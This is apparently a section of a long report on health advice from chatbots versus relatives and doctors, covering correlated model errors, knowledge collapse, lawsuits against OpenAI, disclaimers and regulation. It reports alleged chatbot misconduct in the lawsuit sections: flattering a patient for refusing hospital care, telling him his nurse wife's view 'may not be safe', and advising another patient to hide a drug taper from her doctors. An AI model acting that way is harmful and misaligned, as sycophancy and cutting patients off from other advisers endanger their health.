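|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent relatives | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| Chatbot, and a relative who repeats its answer | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Chatbot, and a relative who judges independently | 2% | 26% | 72% |

The chatbot may still be the better single adviser, since it is wrong half as often as either relative. Disagreement between the relatives helps a patient only if he can settle it. If he picks one relative's answer at random whenever they disagree, he is wrong 20% of the time, the same as if he had asked only one. To do better than the chatbot's 10%, he has to settle more than 81% of the disagreements correctly, for instance by seeing a doctor. Someone who cannot afford a doctor might therefore do better with the chatbot alone.

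A chatbot and an independent relative make the best pair in the table, but the relative can easily lose that independence. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) discuss this problem for doctors who work with language models in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*. They cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model gave every diagnosis on the doctor's list 48% of the time when it answered after the doctor, and 3% of the time when it answered first. Models can also sway doctors. In a trial they cite, doctors who received wrong recommendations from a model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in AI. Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own judgment before they see the model's. At home, the husband could describe his symptoms to the chatbot before he types in his wife's opinion, and she could say what she thinks before he reads her the chatbot's answer.

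An independent person can be worth asking even if the chatbot is usually more accurate. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with five language models on 2,133 written cases. Four of the five models did better than the average doctor. Yet when a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual doctor had named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and mixed groups of doctors and models did best. The models are now old, and relatives know far less medicine than doctors. A relative is more likely to add something they have seen, such as grey skin, which a written case would already include.

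### How often chatbots make the same mistake

A second opinion from another company's chatbot could also help, if the two were likely to err on different questions. The best-known evidence that chatbots resemble each other is about their wording and ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models each of 100 open-ended questions 50 times. They scored the answers' similarity on a scale where answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

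Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found this evidence weaker than it looks. Answers to the same question share a subject and a format, so they can score as similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is probably real. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that different instructions made the answers more varied. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers, so their study cannot show whether 25 friends or relatives would have produced more varied metaphors.

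Chatbots making the same mistakes matters more to patients than chatbots using the same phrases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Random picking is a weak comparison, however, because exam writers include tempting wrong answers that would also attract many students.

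Researchers have since found that models make the same mistakes on medical questions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology. When models voted in groups of three, all three chose the same wrong answer in 5.9% of cases. Three models of average accuracy (73.5%) that erred independently would all be wrong on only about 1.9% of questions, and would choose the same wrong answer even less often. The dangerous mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models chose an answer that could have seriously harmed a patient.

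Taking a majority vote among more models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a person polling chatbots has no way to know which one. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, a smaller study, found that whenever two or more models missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer. There were only five such questions, one of which asked for the chance of carrying an inherited disease.

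Other medical tests found more variety. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared the 100 cases on which each of several models did worst. On average, two models' lists had about 39 cases in common (a Jaccard similarity of 0.24). The paper calls this low, though in a set of 1,000 cases chance alone would produce an overlap of only about 10. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, ten versions of language models agreed only moderately on ambiguous cases, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

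A second chatbot will therefore catch some errors, but it is likely to miss errors in the difficult or misleading cases, where the patient most needs a check. None of these tests used questions that patients had typed themselves, and if a patient leaves the same fact out of both conversations, the two chatbots are more likely to make the same mistake.

### One mistake in many homes

Computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models firms that hire from one pool of applicants. Each firm alone chooses better with a shared ranking algorithm than with its own less accurate staff, but if all the firms use the algorithm, together they can end up with worse employees. Once the first firm has hired the top applicant, the second learns nothing new from the same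 ranking.

This result applies only partly to health, since patients do not compete for a diagnosis. The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) describes outcome homogenization, in which the same person gets a bad result from every decision-maker. A medical example would be a patient whose symptoms mislead every chatbot. The researchers suspected that systems built from shared components would produce more outcome homogenization, but their results for systems built on the same large model were mixed.

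Suppose a million people ask about a symptom and each has a 10% chance of a wrong first answer. On average 100,000 of them will get one whether the errors are independent or shared, but shared errors change which people those are. Relatives' mistakes are scattered among patients, whereas a chatbot can give the same kind of patient bad advice nearly every time. ChatGPT Health, for example, repeatedly rated the same worsening asthma attack as less urgent than it was. Other people with the same illness would probably have had the same answer, so comparing answers would not reveal the mistake. But a developer who learns of it can correct it for everyone at once, which nobody can do for a mistaken belief about asthma in a million families.

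Chatbots can also shift many patients' care in one direction without making an obvious error. Chen and colleagues tested this in June 2025 at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. They randomly offered a chatbot to half of the patients who had booked online with certain doctors, and compared 11,666 visits. In replies that discussed diagnostic tests, the chatbot recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time, but it nearly always attached warnings to traditional Chinese medicines and antibiotics. Patients offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a baseline of 23%.

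Only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot, so the estimated effect on users is much larger, with prescriptions down 27 percentage points and tests up 16 points. Total spending did not change. When Chen and colleagues sent the same patients' opening messages to six other models, all six also favoured tests over medicines. The models varied widely in how cautious they were about medicines, so Chen and colleagues suggest that this caution reflects developers' choices more than medical evidence.

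Nobody knows whether the Sichuan patients were better off. Chinese hospitals overprescribe antibiotics, so discouraging their use may have helped, but some of the extra tests may have been useless. Relatives also influence patients, but some favour traditional medicine and others favour hospitals, so their effects partly cancel out across a city.

### Families and doctors are not independent either

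The case against uniform advice is weaker if people's existing advisers also tend to make the same errors as one another, as those in the closed networks in the stroke study seem to have done. In the formula, such a family has a high ρ. A chatbot has no ties to the family and may offer an opinion its members would not have reached on their own. Chatbots may therefore add variety within a household while making different households more alike. For a single patient's decision, the variety within the household matters more.

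Doctors use medical guidelines to make their advice uniform, so that a patient with chest pain gets the same answer in every town. A man with chest pain loses nothing if his wife, friend and pharmacist all tell him to call an ambulance. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), a test of 41 models on mental health questions, found that 95% of replies to patients and caregivers recommended consulting a professional, which was probably good advice for many of the questions. Uniform advice does harm when it is wrong, or when the right answer depends on what the patient wants, such as whether to accept a treatment's side effects for a modest benefit.

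Chatbots could restore some variety by adapting their answers to each user. Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Question, Different Answers* by posing as twelve invented people and asking six models how to quit smoking. GPT-5.5 named prescription medicines in 22% of its answers to 16-year-olds and in 88% of its answers to 40-year-olds. Part of this gap is medically justified, because US regulators have not approved these medicines for adolescents. Five of the six models also gave fewer facts to people who claimed expertise, such as a lung doctor who smoked, than to people who claimed none, which is harder to justify.

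Yousefi and colleagues propose a "factual floor", a set of core facts that every user receives when they are relevant, while tone and vocabulary vary, much as they do with a good doctor. Instructing the models to follow this approach narrowed the gap between teenagers and adults in all six. They add that a sensible floor must still take age into account.

Varied answers also give no protection if they vary only because users' opinions do. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients who had already settled on a wrong diagnosis told it to six older models. Between 47% and 81% of the models' errors matched the patient's guess, compared with 33% expected by chance. If two sisters hold different wrong beliefs about a rash, such a chatbot might agree with each of them, and each would take its answer as independent confirmation.

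Some variety is also superficial. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compared answers to the same health questions from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Health and OpenAI's developer interface. The answers differed in form, and ChatGPT and the developer interface often cited different web pages. But the recommended level of care varied about as much between the three as between repeated answers from one of them.

### The knowledge-collapse model

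A person who asks a chatbot may also stop contributing to what other people know. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) modeled this danger mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how diseases and treatments work, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. A person who makes the effort to learn gains both kinds, and the general knowledge spreads to others in the same group, called an "island".

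People in the model decide how much effort to put into learning based on how much it helps them understand their own case, ignoring the small amount it adds to everyone else's general knowledge. When an AI system gives them accurate advice about their own case, they make less effort, and each of them is better off for the moment. But they also add less to the group's general knowledge, while old knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. With less general knowledge to apply, learning about one's own case becomes less useful, so people make even less effort.

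The stock of general knowledge, X, changes from one period to the next according to

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

where e is each person's effort, I is the number of people in the group, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. Suppose X is 1 and Σ² is 0.2. The group must then contribute 0.25 in each period (the λIe part) to keep the stock at 1. If everyone stops, the stock falls to 0.83 after one period and to half its original size after five.

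Whether general knowledge falls to zero depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1% fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by less than 4%, general knowledge shrinks as the AI improves but settles at a positive level. If effort responds more strongly, a group that starts with too little general knowledge eventually loses all of it, and above a certain level of AI accuracy every group does. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. Moderately accurate AI can make people better off in the long run, but very accurate AI makes them worse off, so the researchers consider a policy of deliberately making its recommendations less precise. Larger groups that pool what they learn always do better.

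The model is theoretical, and the paper mentions conditions that would soften its result. Years of compulsory training keep doctors' effort from falling far, and new knowledge that AI generates without human effort prevents a fall to zero. The paper cites the decline of Stack Overflow as a sign that AI already reduces shared knowledge, but evidence from Reddit's advice communities does not show the same decline.

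### Whether the model fits what families know

A family resembles one of the model's islands. A woman who asks her mother about a cough wants help with the cough, but she may also learn which illnesses run in the family, which clinic treated her aunt well, and which tablets made her brother sick. Her children may overhear it too. If she asks a chatbot instead, she may get a better answer about the cough but hear none of the rest. She would have no reason to count this as a loss, and would behave as people in the model do.

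But in the model, AI is good at the particular case, and general knowledge means medical science, which researchers and doctors maintain whether or not people ask their families for advice. Today's chatbots are strong on general medicine, while relatives usually know more about the case. In the model, people with better general knowledge put more effort into understanding their own case, so a chatbot that explains heart disease well could give the man with the tight chest more to discuss with his wife. The model's warning would apply better to an assistant that remembers years of a family's symptoms.

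Incentives may also have too little effect on people's willingness to talk about illness to cause a collapse. Many of the conversations in the Middlesbrough study came up in passing, and someone who mentions a sore knee over dinner probably isn't weighing the benefit of learning something. No study has measured how much these conversations decline when chatbots improve.

Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model contains no older people. Everyone in it lives for one period and learns only for private benefit. Real grandmothers pass on what they know because they care what happens to their descendants, and a chatbot does not remove that motive. Robbins points out that even a few such people would supply knowledge after everyone else had stopped learning, so the stock of knowledge could not fall to zero. The mathematics is convincing, since Acemoglu and colleagues reach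 the same result for knowledge that AI generates. The argument is less reassuring about families, because a grandmother can pass on a warning only if her grandchildren listen, and they may tell her less about their symptoms once they ask a chatbot.

The model also treats every contribution as improving the group's knowledge on average. But families pass on errors too, such as the grandmother's theory about the family's twins in Low and colleagues' interviews. Losing that belief might be a gain, but forgetting a relative's bad reaction to an anaesthetic could be fatal. A family could preserve that kind of medical history by writing it down, and a chatbot could help.

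Local knowledge may be harder to replace. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a later theoretical paper, compares one global system that pools everybody's information with several local systems that draw on nearby or specialised sources. In its model, replacing the local systems with the global one makes learning worse on at least one subject. The paper does not cover illness, but neighbours pool information in this way. Suppose five families on one street have stomach trouble in the same week. If they talk, somebody may notice that all five drink from the same well. If each asks a chatbot instead, all five may get sound advice about fluids and rest but keep drinking the water. The chatbot company could detect the cluster sooner than the neighbours would, but only if it looked for such patterns, and it would also need someone to warn.

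## Who answers for bad advice

A friend whose bad advice led to a death would have to face the family, but a developer whose chatbot gave the same advice would probably never hear of the death unless the family found the conversation and took it to a lawyer. Several families have now done so, and American courts will have to decide how far a company is legally responsible for what its chatbot tells a sick person.

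### What it takes to answer for advice

An accountable adviser is someone the patient can identify, and who can explain the advice, faces some consequence if it was bad, helps to make amends, and advises differently next time. Relatives, doctors and chatbot developers are strong on different criteria.

| | Relative or friend | Doctor | Chatbot's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identifiable** | Yes | Yes, by name and licence number | The company is, but the people who shaped the answer rarely are |
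| **Explains the advice** | If asked, from memory | Yes, with written notes | The chatbot produces reasons on request; the company explains mainly after a public failure or in court |
| **Suffers consequences** | Guilt, blame, a damaged relationship | Complaints, lawsuits, loss of licence | Lawsuits, fines, lost customers |
| **Makes amends** | Care and company, seldom money | Further treatment, and insurance money | Money, if the patient wins or settles |
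| **Changes** | Perhaps, for one family | Perhaps, for one practice | For every user at once, though users cannot easily check |

Relatives have almost no legal liability for ordinary advice. California's ban on practising medicine without a licence even exempts "the domestic administration of family remedies". They do, however, have to face the patient for years, which makes them careful but can also make them reluctant to insist. The spouses in Alonzo's study were slower than colleagues to call for help, although they had far more to lose. A close family can be very accountable to the patient and still give bad advice, such as waiting until morning to get help.

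A doctor answers for bad advice mostly through institutions. Patients don't need to know the doctor well, because they can rely on a licensing board, the courts and an insurer. A chatbot developer answers to the courts, but has no licensing board and no personal relationship with the patient.

A chatbot can explain its advice at any length, but that explanation is new text and may not describe how it reached its original answer. The conversation does leave a word-for-word record, however. Few patients could prove what a relative told them months ago, while the lawsuits against OpenAI quote ChatGPT's messages with their dates.

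### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, survived a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking the arteries of the lungs) on 13 July 2025. His complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026), blames the embolism on several weeks of advice from ChatGPT's GPT-4o model.

Winters had been ill since 2022, and several doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms. In October 2024 he asked ChatGPT about a numb thigh, and it listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. By the following February it was interpreting his prostate test and offering him a treatment plan, and it reminded him to see a professional less often as the conversations grew longer. In June 2025 he began having dizzy spells, including one during a sermon. ChatGPT attributed them to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control heart rate and blood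 pressure. It encouraged him to rest in his recliner and told him that he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend." Hours before the embolism he asked about tenderness in his groin, which ChatGPT called "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his existing complaints.

People around Winters had been urging him to go to hospital. When he wrote that his church thought he was crazy for staying at home, ChatGPT praised his choice as brave and said that most people, including well-meaning church members, did not understand it. On 14 July, the day after the embolism, he wrote that his wife, a registered nurse, was going to make him attend the rehabilitation his doctors recommended. ChatGPT replied that her opinion "may not be safe for your unique situation." If the quotations are accurate, ChatGPT was weakening the kind of pressure that Zola called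 sanctioning, in this case from a relative with medical training.

The medical account is less clear than the legal one. His doctors attributed the embolism to immobility, which supports the claim that advice to stay in the recliner caused it. They also thought that small earlier embolisms might have caused the dizziness. In that case, the clotting began before he stayed in the recliner, and ChatGPT's failure was that it did not send him to a doctor. Paramedics who examined him after the sermon had judged him stable, so he had some reassurance from people too. One hospital note records the dysautonomia as "self-diagnosed from the internet", which attributes to him a diagnosis he says ChatGPT gave him.

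When Winters challenged ChatGPT for recommending drugs it had earlier discouraged, it admitted the contradiction, then justified the change at length by saying his nervous system had needed to settle before it could cope with medication. A doctor who changed course like this would have notes from the earlier visit that a colleague could read, but Winters had only ChatGPT's own fluent explanation.

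His lawyers bring eight claims. In four, they argue that ChatGPT was defectively designed or carried inadequate warnings, pointing to its memory, human manner and tendency to agree. In another, they argue that OpenAI in effect practised medicine without a licence. Two more are under unfair-competition law and the privacy clause of California's constitution, and one is against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, for allegedly taking charge of safety work and rushing it. The lawyers also name ten unidentified employees and ten unidentified investors as defendants, which shows how hard it is to identify the people behind a chatbot's answer.

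Parts of the complaint look weak. One of the two licensing laws it relies on took effect in January 2026, six months after the embolism. It also includes a claim for "survival damages", which belong to the estates of people who have died, and an allegation that the product encouraged delusions, which did not happen to Winters. His lawyers seem to have reused text from other cases.

OpenAI says it does not intend ChatGPT to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). This is a better defense against the licensing claim than against the design claim, because a company can be responsible for a use it did not intend but could easily foresee. *AI in Health Care*, a briefing on the case by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that the court has joined it with other suits against OpenAI in San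 Francisco under the name "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". Lawyers for the families had asked for a joint proceeding in a 2025 petition, *In re: ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation*. The case has not gone to trial, and the parties may settle before it does.

### Wan v. OpenAI and the overdose case

Bowen Wan, a software engineer at Amazon who had epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman in California in late October. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their central allegation, that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the drug that was keeping her alive. She went from 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to none, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* reports that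 they also allege ChatGPT advised her to hide the change from her doctors.

No court has tested these allegations. The last is the most serious if true, because the chatbot would have helped to shut out the people who could have caught the mistake. A sister who gave the same advice would at least have known that Wan had stopped her tablets, and might have watched her for seizures.

The parents of Sam Nelson, a student at the University of California, Merced, sued OpenAI in May 2026 over his fatal overdose. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), the family alleges that ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant drug with opioid-like effects, and suggested that he could add Benadryl. Friends give one another advice like this too, but police and parents can ask a friend what happened that night, and the friend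 has to live with having given the advice.

### The states' lawsuits

A family that sues has to show that the chatbot's advice caused its own loss. State attorneys general can instead argue that OpenAI misled the public about its product, without tracing one patient's illness to one message. Florida's attorney general sued first, in June 2026, partly under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. Eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October ("Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI", Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, among other harms. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) mentions an October suit by Iowa's attorney general, who accused the company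 of "hurting kids" and lying to the state's residents.

OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The lawsuits are at an early stage and focus more on children's safety than on health advice, so a state could win without a court ruling on chatbot advice to someone with chest pain.

ArentFox Schiff also describes a case that concerns identity more directly. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. The state alleges that some characters posed as licensed medical professionals and that one made up a licence number. If so, a patient could not have found that adviser in a register.

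### What disclaimers do

A disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" can warn the user and protect the company. It may protect the company even if nobody reads it, but it works as a warning only if the user acts on it.

Developers have largely dropped medical disclaimers from chatbots' answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 health questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted the answers that included a disclaimer. The share fell from 26.3% for the 2022 models to just under 1% for the 2025 models. For interpretations of medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025.

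Sharma and colleagues counted statements that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice, but not suggestions to see a doctor. That probably explains why chatbots in the *Curbside Chatbots* test still nearly always recommended a professional, since a chatbot can do that while speaking as if it were qualified itself. Sharma's study also measured single answers, while Winters alleges that the reminders faded over months of talk with one user.

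It is harder to say whether the missing disclaimers matter. Winters's lawyers argue that proper warnings would have prevented his injury. But he kept relying on ChatGPT despite its label saying that it could make mistakes and that users should check important information, and despite much stronger warnings from his wife and his congregation. Another line of small print is unlikely to have changed his mind, although a plain refusal to guess from ChatGPT, which he trusted, might have.

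In October 2025, after the embolism, OpenAI revised its usage policies. According to the lawyers, the new version forbids users from using ChatGPT for personalised medical advice without the involvement of a licensed professional. Less than three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records.

### How the law classes a general chatbot

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software whose maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating an illness. A step counter is therefore excluded, while an app that reads heart tracings for signs of disease is still a device. The Act also exempted some software that advises doctors, if the doctor can review the reasons for a recommendation,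 but it has no matching exemption for software that advises patients.

The maker of a general chatbot sells it for recipes, essays and tax questions and says that it does not diagnose, yet the chatbot will tell a man that the tightness in his chest sounds like reflux. The disclaimer helps keep the product outside medical device law, because regulators look mainly at what the maker claims. Outside that law, nobody has to prove before launch that the chatbot's medical answers are safe. According to ArentFox Schiff, the FDA's advisers on digital health are considering whether generative AI tools for mental health are devices.

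*Emerging shadow health systems* (van Kolfschooten and Petročnik, 2026) explains that European law has the same gap. The title refers to private services that do some of the work of a health system without its safeguards. Whether a chatbot counts as a medical device under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation also depends on the purpose its manufacturer declares, as the EU Court of Justice has confirmed. Medical devices that use AI generally count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on risk management, bias and documentation. A chatbot that isn't classed as a medical device therefore usually avoids those duties too. The remaining rules require chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI, ban purposefully manipulative systems, and regulate general-purpose models. None of them requires evidence that the medical advice is sound.

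Consumer law covers some of the rest. The EU's general product safety rules apply to risks to health, but nobody has yet written standards defining a safe health chatbot. Rules against misleading claims mainly protect people's money. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik propose that software which processes clinical-grade health data and gives personalised guidance should count as medical unless the company shows otherwise. This would cover ChatGPT Health when a user connects medical records to it. It might not cover an ordinary chatbot when someone types two lines about his chest, which is how most people ask.

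Courts have been reluctant to treat bad advice as a defective product, even when it injures someone. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. In 1991 an American appeals court had ruled similarly against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. These rulings probably explain why Winters's lawyers attack ChatGPT's memory and flattery more than its medical facts. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can remember a user's religion or praise him for ignoring his wife. A new EU directive, due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product, but courts will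 still have to separate the software from the information it gives.

A Utah draft bill dated 24 November 2026 would regulate AI in medical care, require that patients be told when certain systems are in use, and set out who can be legally responsible when an AI error harms a patient. Tanatarova lists developers, doctors and healthcare organisations among those who could be held responsible. Sharing responsibility makes sense in a clinic, where a doctor may have accepted or overruled the AI's advice, but at home there is often nobody except the patient to share it with.

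### Whether liability would push people back to worse advice

Some people fear that if developers had to pay for every bad answer, chatbots would stop answering health questions, and users would go back to worse sources. An invented example shows that this argument has some merit. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions about symptoms. It gets 1,000 people to hospital who would have waited too long, and keeps 100 at home who would otherwise have gone. Ending the service would leave 900 more people harmed. But if the developer owes $500,000 to each of the 100, it pays $50 million, while the 1,000 owe it nothing beyond their subscriptions. If the developer earns less than $50 million from health questions, it would make more money by refusing them.

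Without liability, though, the developer saves nothing by reducing the 100 to 50, while with liability it saves $25 million. Liability gives the developer a financial reason both to refuse questions and to improve its answers, and its choice depends on what each costs.

The evidence so far suggests that the threat of lawsuits has not made chatbots refuse to give health advice. The first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, came in August 2025. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health five months later. In May 2026 it announced a model that it said made 71% fewer factual errors on health, after more than 260 physicians helped review answers. The suits may have had nothing to do with either decision, and none of the cases described here has produced a verdict, so the company has not yet faced their full consequences. Strict regulation may have had more effect.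 OpenAI left the EU, Britain and Switzerland out of the launch of ChatGPT Health, which van Kolfschooten and Petročnik read as a sign that it expected trouble with regulators there. Europeans could still ask ordinary ChatGPT about their symptoms.

If a chatbot refused to advise them, only some people would fall back on something worse. Chatbot users in Bean and colleagues' trial did no better than people who mostly searched the web, so someone with a browser and a sensible family might lose little. Winters would still have had his wife, a nurse, and a congregation telling him to go to hospital, though he might also have gone back to searching late at night. Someone in pain at three in the morning with no doctor or family would lose the most.

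The form of liability matters more than its strength. Winters wants the court to make ChatGPT refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment, with no way around the refusals, and to pause ChatGPT Health until independent auditors approve it. That order would cause the refusals that critics of liability fear, whereas damages would let OpenAI choose a remedy. A negligence rule, under which the company pays only if it was careless, gives it less reason to refuse than strict liability, under which it can owe money for a defect even if it was careful. But even strict liability in California includes a test that weighs a design's risks against its benefits, so OpenAI could count the people its advice had helped.

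A chatbot can also limit its refusals to certain requests. Someone who wants to stop an epilepsy drug normally has a prescriber and can phone a pharmacist, so a chatbot that declined to write a tapering schedule would in most cases send her to better advice. But refusing to answer a question about a tight chest at night could delay help by half an hour.

Some companies already involve clinicians in their health chatbots. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) compares five health assistants and finds that Amazon's can refer users to clinicians at its One Medical practices, while licensed providers review users' records for Verily Me, made by a sister company of Google. A patient harmed by these clinicians' advice could report them to a licensing board. But Amazon's users need a membership or must pay for the visit, and many people turn to chatbots because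 they cannot afford one.

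## Whether assistants should point people back to family and friends

Amazon's health assistant can refer a user to a clinician for a fee. Any chatbot could suggest, for free, that a man with a tight chest talk to his wife in the next room. Developers could have chatbots suggest talking to someone at home whenever a user asks about a symptom. Many users would benefit, but some would be harmed, because a two-line message about a symptom doesn't show whether the person at home is kind, frightening or misinformed about medicine.

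### From saying nothing to sending an alert

The table sets out five options, from the weakest to the strongest, as they would apply in the chest case.

| What the chatbot does | In the chest case | Who learns of the symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about other people | It answers the question about the antacid | Nobody, unless he mentions it |
| Asks whether someone nearby can help | It asks whether anyone is at home with him | Whoever he decides to tell |
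| Helps write a message | It drafts two lines to his friend | The friend, and anyone who reads the friend's phone |
| Suggests bringing a relative to the appointment | It proposes that his wife come to see the doctor | His wife, who also hears whatever else comes up |
| Alerts a contact chosen in advance | It sends his wife a notice | His wife, whether or not he wants that tonight |

He can ignore a question or delete a draft, but he can't take back a message once his wife has read it. The further down the table a chatbot goes, the more certain it needs to be that she is the right person to tell.

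Asking whether anyone is there takes little time and also improves the medical advice. A man alone in the house should unlock the front door before he feels any worse, so that help can get in. If his wife is there, she can do that for him and mention facts that he leaves out. The chatbot would do better to ask what she has noticed than what she thinks is wrong, because a relative with mistaken ideas about medicine can still see that his face is grey.

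People already use chatbots to write to relatives. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts about mental health, found users who had ChatGPT write text messages and emails, and others who said it had made emotionally intense conversations with family less stressful. A draft suits a message that someone has put off for weeks, such as telling a brother about a biopsy, but it doesn't help in a face-to-face conversation with a spouse at home.

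The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, allows the assistant to suggest ways of approaching a peer but never to message that person on its own. The October version (OpenAI, 2025) tells the assistant to consider whether a person is trustworthy and whether the user's request covers the disclosure before dealing with that person on the user's behalf. These precautions matter more now that personal agents can send email from a user's own account.

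### How Trusted Contact works

ChatGPT already offers a version of the strongest option. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026) describes an optional feature that can notify someone close to a user who may be in danger of self-harm.

1. An adult user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings, such as a friend, a relative or a carer.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role. The feature stays off unless they accept within a week, and if they decline, the user can ask someone else.
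3. Automated systems monitor the user's conversations for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger.
4. If they detect it, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact, and suggests ways to start the conversation.
5. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour.
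6. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a brief email, text message or in-app notice. It gives the general reason, asks the contact to check in and links to advice on difficult conversations. It leaves out the details and the transcript.

The second step eases the fear of being a burden, because anyone who accepts the invitation has already agreed to hear bad news.

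Users also choose a contact before they are in crisis. This matters because Varadarajan and colleagues found that the more acute people's condition was, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis. A feature that asked for permission during a crisis would therefore get it least often from the people in most danger. But users can remove the contact at any time, presumably including during a crisis. The warning in the fourth step is fair to users, but it may also teach some of them to phrase things more carefully. OpenAI's announcement has no figures on how many users have named a contact, how many alerts have gone out or what happened afterwards.

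Trusted Contact covers only self-harm. If the man with the tight chest had named his wife as his contact, ChatGPT would not have notified her about his heart.

OpenAI could extend the feature to physical emergencies, but it would work badly. Suppose 10,000 users with a contact ask about chest symptoms, and 100 of them are having an emergency. If the detector catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, it will send 585 alerts, of which 495, or about 85%, are false. After two or three false alerts, a contact may stop reading them. Human reviewers could remove many of the false alerts, but an hour's review is too long during a heart attack. The chatbot can immediately tell the user to call an ambulance.

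A plan made in advance, like the one Dhand and colleagues suggested for stroke patients with small networks, would not need a detector or a reviewer. When a user first sets up a health profile, a chatbot with a memory could ask which friend they would call, then remind them of the name when something urgent comes up and leave them to make the call.

### What the developers' published rules require

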